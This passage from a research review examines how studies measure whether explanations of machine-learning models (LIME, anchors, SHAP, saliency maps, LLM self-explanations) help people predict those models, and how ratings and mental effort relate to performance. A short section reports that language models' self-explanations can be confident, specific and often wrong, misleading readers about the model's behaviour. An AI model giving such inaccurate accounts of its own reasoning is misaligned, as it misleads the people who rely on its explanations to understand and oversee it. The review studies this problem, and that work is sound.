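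| Test records | Drawn at random | Model wrong on half | May hurt anchors, if these records need long rules |
| Explanations to remember | One or two | 16 | Probably hurts anchors |
| Display of LIME | Students had to combine the weights | Sum of the weights and model output included | Probably helps LIME |
| Display of anchors | "If" and "then" labelled | No such labels | May hurt anchors |

The published figures support the first effect, and the rest are inferences from how the methods work. Dorsch and Moll's point about labels is reasonable, but they overlook a difference in how the teams presented LIME. Many students in 2018 found it easier to apply anchors than to combine the weights in LIME explanations. Hase and Bansal printed the total beside the individual weights. Students still had to adjust the total for a new record, but they could see how the weights produced an output. If display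 matters, it may have raised LIME's score as well as lowered the score for anchors.

### Editing the input and scoring near misses

Even if two teams agree on who answers what, they can reach different conclusions if they measure understanding differently. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) had 173 crowd workers try to change the output of models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. For each review, a worker first guessed the model's answer, then had three minutes to edit the text so that the model became less confident. The worker could see the model's confidence change after each edit. The rules forbade edits that changed the reviewer's opinion of the hotel.

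The researchers also addressed the memory problem in the earlier forward test. They placed a test review after every two training reviews instead of leaving all the tests until the end. Workers saw explanations during training but not in the tests.

One of the models was BERT, a neural network for processing language. Some workers saw its LIME weights, and others saw integrated gradients, a feature attribution calculated from how the output responds to gradual changes in the input. Arora and colleagues also trained a simple linear model to imitate BERT on other hotel reviews, and highlighted words for two more groups according to that model's weights. One of these two groups also saw lists of the 20 words that the linear model associated most strongly with each class.

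| Explanation during training | Correct predictions of BERT's answer | Test reviews whose answer workers reversed | Average drop in BERT's confidence in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| Weights from the linear imitation | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| The same weights and word lists | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

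None of the explanations significantly improved workers' predictions of the model's answers, so a study that measured only prediction would have found no significant benefit. But in the editing test, workers who had seen the word lists reversed significantly more answers than those with no explanation.

Workers in the LIME group made 67% of their first word substitutions among the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words, so inattention doesn't explain LIME's poor results. Editing the words LIME highlighted reduced BERT's confidence less than editing those highlighted by integrated gradients or the linear imitation.

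The prediction measure was also crude because it combined guesses from training and testing, including guesses workers made before they had learned much. The two tasks also require different knowledge. Knowing a few influential words can be enough to reverse an answer, but predicting the answer requires judging the combined effect of all the words in a review.

Scoring can hide differences too, because a right-or-wrong score treats a near miss like a wild guess. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) proposed alternatives for AI players that assign a value to every possible move. One of them is

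loss in value = AI's value for the move it chose − AI's value for the move the person predicted

In the paper's example, a person who predicts the second-best move loses 0.0109 when the AI rates the top two moves almost equally, but about four times as much, 0.0427, when the AI rates the best move further above the second.

*Loss in Value* (Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, 2025) applied this score to 69 people who predicted 17 moves by an AI in an expanded version of tic-tac-toe. About half saw the original explanations, and the rest saw redesigned ones. Right-or-wrong scoring showed a noticeable difference between the groups on one move, while loss in value showed differences on six.

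The redesigned version listed the five best options the AI had considered for its previous move. On three of the six moves, those options were still good predictions. On the other three, the game had changed direction, and people who relied on the old list did worse. Hamid and colleagues identified the six moves from visible differences in their charts, so some of those differences may be due to chance.

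The same idea applies to the census task, even though it has only two answers. The model gave the blue-collar man a 0.57 probability of earning over $50,000. Someone who expects the model to predict "at most $50,000" for him has misunderstood it less than someone who makes the same mistake about a person with a probability of 0.99. Both census teams scored these two mistakes as equally wrong.

### Language models that explain themselves

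Researchers now use counterfactual simulation to test the explanations that large language models write for their own answers. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that says dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim. A reader would expect the model to say that starfish swim too. If it doesn't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though its answer about dolphins was correct.

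Limpijankit and colleagues studied how GPT-4 Turbo explained its news summaries and medical suggestions. They split each explanation into points and had people check which ones reappeared when the model handled a related case. On average, 81% to 89% of the points reappeared in the news summaries, depending on how the researchers obtained the explanation, but only 51% to 59% did in the medical suggestions.

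These scores leave out new cases to which the explanation did not fully apply (2 of 76 news cases and 38 of 90 medical ones), so they resemble the precision of students who could say "I don't know". The researchers also measured how varied the remaining cases were, which serves a similar purpose to measuring coverage. Their precision score doesn't compare readers with and without explanations, so it can't show how much the explanations helped.

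In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to an altered version, first without an explanation and then with one. Accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, although average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

The gain depended on how the researchers altered the question. It was 6 points when they added background facts, but when they had language models write the new question, results ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. The sample was too small to establish these differences firmly, but they show how the choice of test questions could make the same explanations look useful or useless.

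Hong and Roth also used language models in place of people. With explanations, a weaker model's accuracy rose by about 30 points and a stronger model's by about 15, far more than the volunteers' 2 points. On the items that people had also answered, the language model matched their answers only about 60% of the time. A gain for a language model is therefore poor evidence of a similar gain for people.

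Studies with artificial readers also disagree. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that every model it tested gave explanations that helped other models predict that model's behavior, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports no gain from the ordinary explanations of two models. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves better, the explanations helped weak artificial readers but hurt strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. The second study focused on unusual behavior and mistakes, which may be harder for a model to explain.

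Some newer studies use controls like those in the 2020 experiment. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has the reader predict each answer with and without an explanation. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) warns its artificial reader not to assume that the model will answer correctly. The warning addresses the same problem as balancing the records, but it works only if the reader follows it.

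### Explanations that misdescribe the model

An explanation method may describe one model accurately and another poorly, so two teams can use the same software and show people explanations of different quality. In simulations by Ribeiro and colleagues, a program that applied LIME to every prisoner record correctly predicted a simple model's outputs 77% of the time and a neural network's 66% of the time. When the program used anchors, which are rules, it was right 96% and 93% of the time on the records the rules covered.

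*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how such differences affect people. The study showed 200 participants line charts that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. Each line contained a peak or a valley that determined its class, hidden among random rises and falls of similar size. A heatmap highlighted part of the line, as a feature attribution might. It showed people where to look but not whether the answer was "peak" or "valley", so they could not copy the AI's answer from it.

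The researchers simulated the AI's answers instead of using a real model, which let them control exactly how correct the heatmaps were. For some participants, the highlighted area matched the right part of the line. For others, the researchers shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it matched. Each person practised on 20 charts with feedback and then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Average accuracy in predicting the AI |
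|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Participants were clearly less accurate with heatmaps that were 70% correct than with fully correct ones. Their accuracy barely fell further with heatmaps that were 55% correct, and the researchers could rule out an additional drop of 10 points or more. The comparison between 85% correct and fully correct heatmaps was inconclusive. The results suggest that most people learn almost nothing from heatmaps whose correctness is below a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%.

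Even fully correct heatmaps helped only some people. Of the 51 participants who saw them, 23 correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, while many others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule the AI used. Nobody who saw heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct predicted more than 15 answers correctly.

Every participant saw a heatmap, so the experiment didn't test whether a partly wrong heatmap is worse than none. The charts were artificial, and the threshold may be different for LIME or anchors on census records. But if a similar threshold exists there, one team could find that a method works and another that it fails because the method described the first team's model more accurately. The two census teams shared code and data preparation, which makes a large difference in explanation quality less likely. However, neither team reports the accuracy of the particular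 explanations its students saw, so this cause remains possible.

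## Do people's own ratings show which explanations work?

A prediction test takes time to design and run, and its result can depend on details such as whether people may decline to answer. Asking people what they thought of an explanation is much easier.

Researchers ask people whether an explanation made it easier to do a task such as checking the AI's answer (helpfulness), how well they think they know how the model works (understanding), how far they would depend on it (trust), and whether they feel able to say what it will do next (predictability). Researchers can check most of these ratings against performance. People who say they understand a model should do well at forward simulation, and people whose trust is well placed should show appropriate reliance.

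Ratings can differ from performance because people have to judge their own understanding without seeing the answers. Someone who has misread a SHAP chart may not notice until a prediction turns out wrong. People may also be rating something else, such as how easy the page was to read or whether they agreed with the AI. In the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people making decisions caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with the explanations most of them preferred.

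### Ratings and correct answers on the census data

Hase and Bansal asked their students to rate explanations as well as predict the model's output. They told the students to give a high rating to any explanation that showed the model's reasons, even if the model's prediction was wrong.

| Method | Census: average rating (1 to 7) | Census: change in accuracy | Film reviews: average rating (1 to 7) | Film reviews: change in accuracy |
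|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 5.36 | +11.25 points | 4.78 | +0.99 points |
| Composite | 5.10 | +0.33 | 4.47 | +3.80 |
| Anchors | 4.99 | +5.01 | 3.86 | +1.71 |
| Decision boundary | 4.61 | +5.27 | 3.85 | −1.93 |
| Prototypes | 4.20 | +1.68 | 4.45 | +3.68 |

On the census data, the students gave their highest ratings to LIME, which also helped them most. But they rated the composite explanation second, and it helped least. On the film reviews, they again rated LIME highest, although it raised their accuracy by only about one point. Only a few students rated each method, so most of these differences in ratings could be due to chance. The ratings for LIME and anchors on the census data are too close to show which the students thought was better.

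Hase and Bansal then checked whether students in the counterfactual test were more likely to answer a question correctly when they gave its explanation a higher rating.

The study found no evidence that people's ratings of explanations predict correct answers. When the rating was 5 rather than 4, the chance of a correct answer differed by between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for the film reviews and between −2.6 and +5.3 for the census records, and both ranges include zero.

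Hase and Bansal point out that this result did not prove there is no link between ratings and accuracy. If accuracy actually rose by 5 percentage points for each step up in rating, it would be about 10 points higher with explanations rated 6 than with those rated 4, nearly as much as LIME added on the census data. The ranges are also compatible with a slight fall in accuracy as ratings rise.

The test might also have missed a link because it was based on whether the student's final answer was correct, not whether the explanation had improved it. Students were already right on about 63% of the counterfactual items before they saw any explanations, so many of their correct answers were probably not due to the explanation they were rating.

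### How perceived understanding changes after a test

People tend to think they understand how things work until they have to explain them. In 2002, the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, after finding that people rated their own knowledge lower once they had tried to explain a device. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether SHAP explanations produce the same illusion. The researchers supervised 40 participants by video call, and another 107 crowd workers completed a similar study alone.

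Participants acted as private lenders. They saw a table of 16 loan requests with a model's estimate of each borrower's risk of default. Cells were red if the attribute had raised the estimate and blue if it had lowered it. Participants could load more requests or invent a borrower and see what the model predicted.

Participants rated their understanding several times on a seven-point scale. A rating of 1 meant they could name the features the model used, and 4 meant they knew which features mattered more than others. A rating of 7 meant they also knew how much each value mattered and how the features interacted.

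| When participants rated their understanding | 40 supervised participants | 107 crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering eight prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

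By the end of the study, 63% of the supervised participants and 72% of the crowd workers rated their understanding lower than they had just after exploring the explanations. Many supervised participants lowered their ratings when they had to write down how the model worked. The crowd workers' ratings barely changed until they saw their results. They had also explored the explanations for an average of only 3.8 minutes, compared with 9.8 for the supervised participants.

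The supervised participants answered 2.85 of the eight prediction questions correctly on average, and the crowd workers 2.66. Guessing would have produced 1.86 correct answers. Some participants who thought aloud remembered, for example, that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, but missed other features that also affected those predictions.

The timing of the question could therefore have changed the study's conclusion. If Chromik and colleagues had stopped after the exploration stage, they would have reported that SHAP explanations improved the crowd workers' perceived understanding. After the test results, the same people rated their understanding lower than before they saw any explanations.

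The study doesn't show that SHAP explanations cause more overconfidence than predictions alone, because no group took the test without explanations. The crowd workers rated their understanding at 4.33 before they saw any explanations, so they may have been overconfident from the start. Their final ratings may not have been accurate either, since even those who got five of the eight questions right tended to lower their ratings.

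### Does the content of an explanation affect its rating?

Language models can now describe explanation charts in plain words. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 participants charts from seven scenarios, with and without descriptions written by GPT-5.6 Sol. The charts came from five explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME. On five-point scales, the descriptions raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26. The benefit appeared in all seven scenarios and was largest for people with the least experience of such charts.

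These results are good evidence that people feel they understand a chart better when text accompanies it. They don't show that people could predict the model better or make better decisions. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure people's mental models objectively. Perceived understanding rose by about 9% of the scale's range. The crowd workers in the loan study reported a gain of about 7% when they first saw SHAP explanations, but it disappeared when they learned their test results.

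The increase in trust is even harder to interpret, because a trust rating can't show whether people would now accept more good advice or more bad advice.

Truss and colleagues also calculated that some of the increase in trust came from people feeling that they understood more. But the same people rated both their trust and their understanding, so a general liking for the version with text could have raised both ratings. To show that understanding caused the trust, the researchers would have had to change people's understanding separately, which they did not do.

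Comparing a chart that has text with one that doesn't cannot show whether the content of the text mattered. Researchers can test this by including a placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but tells the reader nothing new. In a small 2019 experiment with a nutrition app, Eiband and colleagues found that placebo explanations raised trust about as much as real ones.

In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) used placebo explanations in a study of chess puzzles. Crowd workers practised on up to ten puzzles, and an AI recommended a move whenever they made a mistake. One group saw only the recommendation. Another also saw a placebo, such as "This move is the most advantageous". A third saw an actionable explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then attempted up to five test puzzles without help.

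The researchers scored each puzzle by speed and number of moves:

score = 1 ÷ √(number of moves × number of seconds)

Someone who solved a puzzle with two moves in 32 seconds would score 0.125. The average score on the test puzzles was 0.129 for people who had seen actionable explanations, 0.110 for those who had seen none, and 0.102 for those who had seen placebos. The difference between actionable explanations and placebos was statistically significant, but the difference between actionable explanations and none was not. These averages leave out 44% of the test attempts, which were unfinished, very slow or full of mistakes. The researchers removed a similar share from each group.

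In the surveys, the groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were with the practice or the AI, or in how well they thought the AI had explained its moves. A researcher who relied on the surveys would have missed the difference between useful and empty explanations.

Shymanski and colleagues' evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that people were equally satisfied with both kinds of explanation. Only about 30 people in each group answered the survey, and the researchers report no test that rules out a meaningful difference. They had also expected placebos to be more satisfying than no explanation, but found no sign of this. They suspect the explanations annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so the study can't show how people would rate a SHAP chart or an anchor.

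### When higher ratings go with worse performance

In some studies, the people who give the highest ratings do worst. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, had 136 participants read short passages and judge whether an AI had correctly answered a question about each one. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong.

Some participants saw saliency maps, which highlight the words that supposedly mattered to the answer. The researchers generated some maps with integrated gradients or a related method, and made others from the words that people in an earlier study had highlighted to justify their own answers. They told all participants that the answers and explanations came from an AI.

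Participants rated the human highlights 1.2 points more helpful on a five-point scale than those from integrated gradients. Yet they judged 72% of the answers correctly with human highlights, 81% with integrated gradients, and 79% with no highlights. These differences were not statistically significant, and the researchers say the study, with about 15 people in each group, was too small to detect modest effects. The results don't show that integrated gradients helped, but they also show no sign of the advantage for human highlights that the ratings suggested.

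People who trusted the AI more judged fewer answers correctly (a correlation of −0.38). People who were more satisfied with the explanations or found them more helpful also did worse, with correlations of −0.25 and −0.26. This is partly a result of the test's design. Participants accepted 95% of the correct answers but caught only 52% of the wrong ones, so their scores depended mostly on how often they doubted the AI. If the AI is right in a share p of cases and people keep to these rates, then

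average participant's score = 0.95p + 0.52(1 − p)

Someone who accepts every answer scores p, the AI's accuracy. Once p is above about 91%, that is higher than the average participant's score, so the people who trusted the AI most might have done best. A negative link between trust and performance in one study therefore doesn't mean that people who trust an AI more will always do worse.

Participants also rated explanations that supported a correct answer as better and more helpful, although nobody told them which answers were correct. In Hase and Bansal's study, the average rating on the census data was 5.09 for correct predictions and 4.64 for incorrect ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

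Pafla and colleagues suggest that people like a saliency map when it highlights the words they would have chosen themselves. This would explain why the human highlights did so well even though they contained no information about how any model worked. It is also a problem for feature attributions, because when a model relies on something strange, an accurate chart will look wrong to readers, who may give it a low rating.

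### A more precise questionnaire

Ratings of trust or helpfulness might fail to predict simulation accuracy because they measure something different. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, developed a scale for people to rate directly how well they can predict a system. People rate six statements from 1 to 7 by how much they agree, and their score is the average. One of the statements is "I can tell which responses the system will likely give".

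The researchers started with 60 statements and removed unclear or irrelevant ones with help from experts and crowd workers. They then tested the scale on 200 people who saw a made-up system sort colored shapes into two classes. They varied how many examples people saw and how consistent the system was. Ratings differed between these versions, which suggests the scale can detect large differences in predictability.

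A second study checked the scale against participants' predictions. Another 200 people saw how a program classified 20 sentences about restaurants as positive or negative. The program added up scores for the individual words, and some versions included random noise. Participants predicted its answers for new sentences and then completed the scale.

People who felt more able to predict the program were hardly any better at predicting it. The correlation was 0.05 among 200 people, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.09 to 0.19. A strong linear relationship is therefore unlikely, which makes this firmer evidence against relying on ratings than the census study.

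Schuff and colleagues did find that people with higher predictability ratings made moderately more correct predictions, while people with more trust made fewer, in a statistical model that accounted for trust, other ratings and experimental conditions. They conclude that the predictability scale predicts performance. However, the link appears when the model compares people who gave similar answers on the other scales, one of which correlates strongly with the predictability scale (0.86). A researcher who has only the predictability ratings can't use them to tell who will predict the system well.

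Changes to the system also affected ratings and performance differently. Random noise made people's predictions less accurate but did not noticeably lower their predictability ratings. People gave higher ratings with heatmaps than with bar charts showing the same information, but the format had no detectable effect on their predictions. Two teams could therefore test these formats on the same people and disagree about whether one was better if one team collected ratings and the other counted correct predictions.

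Schuff and colleagues suggest that people overlooked the noise because they already had opinions about which sentences were positive. They had no such opinions about the colored shapes, so they had to rely on what they had seen the system do. If this is right, ratings may also be misleading on the census task, where people already have ideas about who earns more than $50,000.

### What ratings can measure that accuracy can't

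An explanation has to be acceptable to its users as well as informative. If loan officers find a chart so tiresome that they close it, the chart won't improve their decisions, even if people do well with it in an experiment. Researchers can't detect this problem from the accuracy scores of participants who had to read the chart, but those participants could report it in a questionnaire.

Schuff and colleagues defend ratings by pointing to similar mismatches in other fields. In a 2019 study of university teaching, Deslauriers and colleagues found that students learned more in classes with active exercises than in lectures but felt they had learned less. Students seem to have mistaken the extra effort of active learning for a lack of progress. If the researchers hadn't asked how much students felt they had learned, they would have missed a reason why students might resist a better way of teaching.

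People may also give up some performance for something they prefer. In a 1985 study of data entry, MacLean and colleagues found that people chose a slower method over a faster one as long as it was no more than 20% slower, so predicting their choice from speed alone would have given the wrong answer.

Ratings can also reveal difficulty that doesn't show up in accuracy. In the saliency-map study, people took longer with the integrated gradients maps than with the human highlights and rated the maps less helpful, though their accuracy did not differ significantly. If two displays lead to equally good decisions, an employer has reason to prefer the one that staff find easier. Researchers also use ratings to measure mental effort, which people can experience even when they get every answer right.

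These are reasons to collect ratings alongside performance scores. But even as a measure of acceptance, a rating given after a single session shows only what people think at that point. To learn whether they will keep using an explanation, researchers would need to observe what they do with it over time.

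## Does the mental effort of reading an explanation explain the conflict?

Dorsch and Moll suggest that feature charts take mental effort to use, and that Hase and Bansal's students could manage this effort while participants in other experiments could not. The idea comes from cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s to explain why some ways of teaching work better than others.

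People reason with their working memory, which holds only a few items at a time. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) cites a 1956 estimate of about seven. How much fits into an item depends on what the person already knows. The letters CIAFBINSA are nine items to someone who reads them one by one, but three to someone who recognises the American agencies CIA, FBI and NSA.

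The theory distinguishes two main sources of load. Intrinsic load comes from the task itself and grows with the number of things a person has to consider together, so judging an income from thirteen attributes has a higher intrinsic load than judging it from two. Extraneous load comes from how the material is presented, such as a legend that readers have to keep looking up. A chart could make a decision easier by showing which two attributes matter, or harder by taking a minute to decode.

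If mental effort explains the conflict, feature charts should take more effort than rules or no explanation, and people should do worse where the effort is greater.

### How researchers measure mental effort

| Measure | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Paas's scale | People rate the effort they invested from 1 to 9 | People who skip the hard part can truthfully report little effort |
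| NASA-TLX, a questionnaire from the American space agency | People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration | The combined score mixes thinking with other things, such as how well people believe they did |
| Response time | Software records how long each answer takes | Slow answers can come from confusion or from care |
| Secondary task | People do something else at the same time, such as reacting to a tone, and slower reactions suggest less spare capacity | The second task uses up capacity and so changes the first |
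| Physiological signals | Equipment records pupil size, eye movements or heart rate | Lighting and stress affect the signals too, and most online studies can't collect them |

The weakness of Paas's scale matters most for the census experiments. A chart can take a lot of mental effort for everyone who tries to use it and still get low effort ratings if most people only glance at it.

Some researchers combine effort with performance in a single score, which they call mental efficiency. The standard formula is

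efficiency = (z-score for performance − z-score for effort) ÷ √2

A z-score is a value's distance from the average, measured in standard deviations. A group that performs half a standard deviation above average with effort half a standard deviation below average has an efficiency of 0.71. A group that is one standard deviation above average in both performance and effort has an efficiency of zero, because the extra effort cancels out the better performance. The averages come from each study's own participants, so efficiency scores from different studies can't be compared directly.

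### Adding eight bars or checking two conditions

In Zhang and colleagues' SHAP experiment, each record had eight attributes and participants saw no confidence score. To work out the model's confidence, they had to get it from the chart. Suppose, as an invented example, that the base value is 0.25 and the bars read as follows:

0.25 + 0.21 − 0.08 + 0.06 − 0.05 + 0.04 + 0.03 − 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.45

The reader has to judge the length and direction of eight bars, keep a running total while adding or subtracting each one, and compare the result with the cutoff of 0.5. The total is just below 0.5, so the model predicts "at most $50,000" with low confidence.

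Readers will probably look for a shortcut, but the obvious ones fail here. The longest bar points towards "over $50,000", and so do five of the eight bars. Dorsch and Moll describe checking whether the bars add up to roughly zero, but this works only when the base value is close to the dividing line. If the base value is 0.25 and the bars cancel out, the model still predicts fairly confidently that the person earns at most $50,000.

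By contrast, the anchor for people who have never married and have no capital gain or loss only requires the reader to look up and check two facts, stopping as soon as one check fails. The reader doesn't have to add anything up and has almost nothing to remember.

The rule is easier to read partly because it gives the model's output but not its confidence. The blue-collar man met all nine conditions of his anchor, yet the model's estimate of his chance of earning over $50,000 was only 0.57. Someone who needs to know how confident the model is can calculate it from the chart with some trouble but can't get it from the rule, and a printed confidence score takes less effort to read than either.

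### Effort on the census task

Weerts and colleagues measured effort directly. Before the accuracy test, their 102 machine learning students judged five census records without SHAP charts and then five others with them, rating their effort on Paas's scale after each one. Average effort was 4.74 without charts and 4.81 with them. An equivalence test ruled out a difference of more than half a point in either direction.

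This result may not settle the matter even for these students, because the comparison has a flaw. Students rated two of the five records with charts as significantly easier than the other three, and the researchers removed those two before comparing the averages. The average with charts therefore comes only from the three harder records, and including all five might have made charts appear to save effort. But the two removed records may have been easy regardless of their charts. The study can't rule this out, because no student rated the same record with and without a chart. Students also always saw the records with charts second, after they had had some practice.

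The records in this experiment had only five attributes, and the researchers had expected charts to save effort only on longer records, where a reader can't keep all the attributes in mind and might welcome a hint about which ones to look at. The records in their second experiment, on school results, had thirteen attributes. There, a chart added an estimated 0.27 points of effort, with a 95% range from 0.11 points less to 0.65 points more. So the charts did not noticeably save effort on the longer records either, and may have added a little. The researchers also recorded how long people took, but drew no conclusion because the times were too irregular for their statistical method.

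Neither result fits the idea that SHAP charts failed because they overloaded people. The students reported about the same effort with charts as without, and were no more accurate. Overload may still explain the failure in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where people had no confidence score and so had to do the arithmetic themselves. But charts also failed with students who had the score, so removing the arithmetic might not have helped.

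In the anchors experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues instead recorded the time students took per prediction, and concluded that anchors required much less effort than LIME. On the census data, students took 13.0 seconds after seeing one anchor and 28.5 seconds after seeing one LIME chart. They had taken 29.8 seconds without any explanation, so LIME did not slow them down.

Students with anchors also answered "I don't know" far more often, which may be quicker than working out an answer. The researchers don't say whether their averages include those items. If they do, and if declining took no time at all, then

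seconds per answer given = seconds per item ÷ coverage

| Data | Explanations seen | Published time, anchors | Published time, LIME | Time per answer given, anchors | Time per answer given, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | One | 13.0 s | 28.5 s | 30 s | 32 s |
| Census | Two | 10.5 s | 37.8 s | 17 s | 48 s |
| Released prisoners | One | 14.4 s | 24.6 s | 59 s | 44 s |
| Released prisoners | Two | 19.2 s | 24.4 s | 42 s | 39 s |

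Under these assumptions, anchors keep a large advantage in only one of the four comparisons, and on the prisoner data they become slower than LIME. The assumptions are extreme, because a student needs at least a few seconds to see that a rule doesn't apply. If declining took five seconds, the times in the first row would be about 24 seconds for anchors and 31 for LIME. The published times probably overstate the difference in effort, at least after one explanation. Still, the students found anchors easier, and 21 of the 26 preferred them.

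After seeing two explanations on the census data, students took more than three times as long with LIME as with anchors, but they also predicted more items correctly, about 7 in 10 compared with 5.4 in 10 with anchors. These figures multiply precision by coverage, so an item a student declined to predict counts as a miss.

Hase and Bansal's result is even harder to explain by reading effort. LIME charts helped their students, but anchors, which are if-then rules and take less work to read, showed no clear benefit. Students who could manage the charts should have been able to manage the rules.

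Remembering an explanation takes a different kind of effort from reading one, and that effort may explain some of the conflict. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, students had to rely on their memory of 16 explained records, which probably hurt anchors more than LIME. In the counterfactual test, students could see the explanation. If memory was the problem, anchors should have done worse than LIME in the first test and about as well in the second. The published averages follow that pattern, but none of the gains was statistically significant, so the pattern may be due to chance.

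Overload may also be why the composite explanation barely helped on the census data, even though it included the LIME chart. Students may have focused on the other three parts or failed to find the useful one. Hase and Bansal report no score for effort, so this is a guess.

### Making explanations longer or simpler

Experimenters can test the effect of mental effort more directly by changing an explanation's complexity and keeping everything else the same. Narayanan and colleagues did this with invented rules about aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. In one version, a computer recommended meals based on each alien's tastes, and in the other it recommended medicines. The rules stayed on the screen while participants checked whether a recommendation followed from them.

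In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) extended the experiment to two more tasks. In the simulation task, people worked out the recommendation themselves. In the counterfactual task, they decided whether a change to the alien's situation would make a difference. Doshi-Velez and Kim were on both teams. The first study recruited 600 crowd workers, and the second recruited 900.

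| Change to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.3 to 3.8 seconds slower | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds slower |
| One more new concept | 4.6 to 8.4 seconds slower | 5.9 to 6.0 seconds slower |
| Concepts written out in full instead of given a name | 11.8 to 15.3 seconds faster | 7.9 to 13.0 seconds faster |
| One more repetition of the same conditions | 2.1 to 2.4 seconds slower | 0.9 to 1.9 seconds slower, not significant |

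Each range covers the meal and medicine versions, and the times are for correct answers only.

The third row compares rules that define "windy" once as "checking the news or coughing" and then use the short word with rules that repeat the whole phrase each time. The researchers expected the definition to save time, but people were faster when the phrase was repeated. With a definition, the reader has to look at another line and then come back. The result suggests that combining several attributes into a new category, such as "financially secure", could make an explanation's rules shorter but slower to use.

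Complexity had much less effect on accuracy. Few of the changes to the rules significantly affected it in the first experiment, and none did in the second. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people who found a rule difficult seem to have taken longer over it instead of making more mistakes. In the first experiment, people even showed signs of becoming more accurate as the number of new concepts rose, perhaps because they had to concentrate.

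The researchers excluded people who failed the practice questions, which helped to remove those who were clicking through for the money. In the second experiment, only 367 of the 900 participants remained. Some of those excluded may have found the rules too hard to follow, in which case the results understate the harm complexity does.

In Lage and colleagues' experiment on rule length, the type of question affected response time more than the length of the rules did. Going from two lines to ten would add about 8 or 9 seconds by their estimates, while counterfactual questions took 14 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions. People were also less accurate on the counterfactual questions. The same explanation may therefore be easy to use in a simulation test but hard to use in a counterfactual one.

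These experiments used rules, so they don't show how much load a chart imposes. Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, developed a way to estimate that. They worked with generalized additive models, in which the prediction is a sum of separate curves, one for each feature:

prediction = constant + f₁(feature 1) + f₂(feature 2) + …

A reader sees one line graph per feature. People tend to take in a line as a series of rises and falls, so the researchers counted each stretch between turning points as one visual chunk. A line that rises with age until 50 and then falls has two. They estimated total load as

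load ∝ chunks in curved lines + α × number of straight lines + β × number of bars

The weights α and β reflect how long a straight line or a bar takes to read and memorise compared with a chunk of a curve. The researchers estimated them in a separate study of reading times. A display with the age curve, one straight line and three bars would have a load of 2 + α + 3β.

Their method uses this count to simplify the display. It smooths wiggly curves, turns some into straight lines and bars, and removes features that contribute little, while trying to keep the model accurate. In a study with 398 people, they found they could reduce load without making the model less accurate, or make the model more accurate without adding load. According to *Human-centred explainable AI*, an account from their university department, NUS Computing, they also tested how well people remembered the explanations and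 applied them to new cases. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues, 2024) later compared properties such as the number of turning points with the load that 57 people reported.

By this count, every eight-bar chart has the same load, 8β. That is reasonable for looking at the bars and memorising them, but the effort of adding them up depends on their lengths. The reader can ignore the other bars if one is much longer than the rest, but needs all eight if they are similar in length and nearly cancel out. A load estimate for SHAP charts would have to include how evenly the weight is spread as well as the number of bars.

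*Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load* (Herm, 2023) found few studies that had measured the mental effort explanations require. Of 2,814 publications that matched its search terms, 17 were relevant, and only 5 of those had tested cognitive load on people. Most of the others discussed it in theory, often assuming that lower load would improve performance.

Herm had 271 prospective physicians use AI explanations of chest X-rays from a COVID-19 case. He compared five types: an overview of how the model works, the changes that would alter its answer, similar cases, the features behind the answer, and the reasons the model did not give a different answer. The type of explanation strongly affected the physicians' mental effort, performance and time taken. Explanations of single predictions scored highest on mental efficiency, which combined all three measures.

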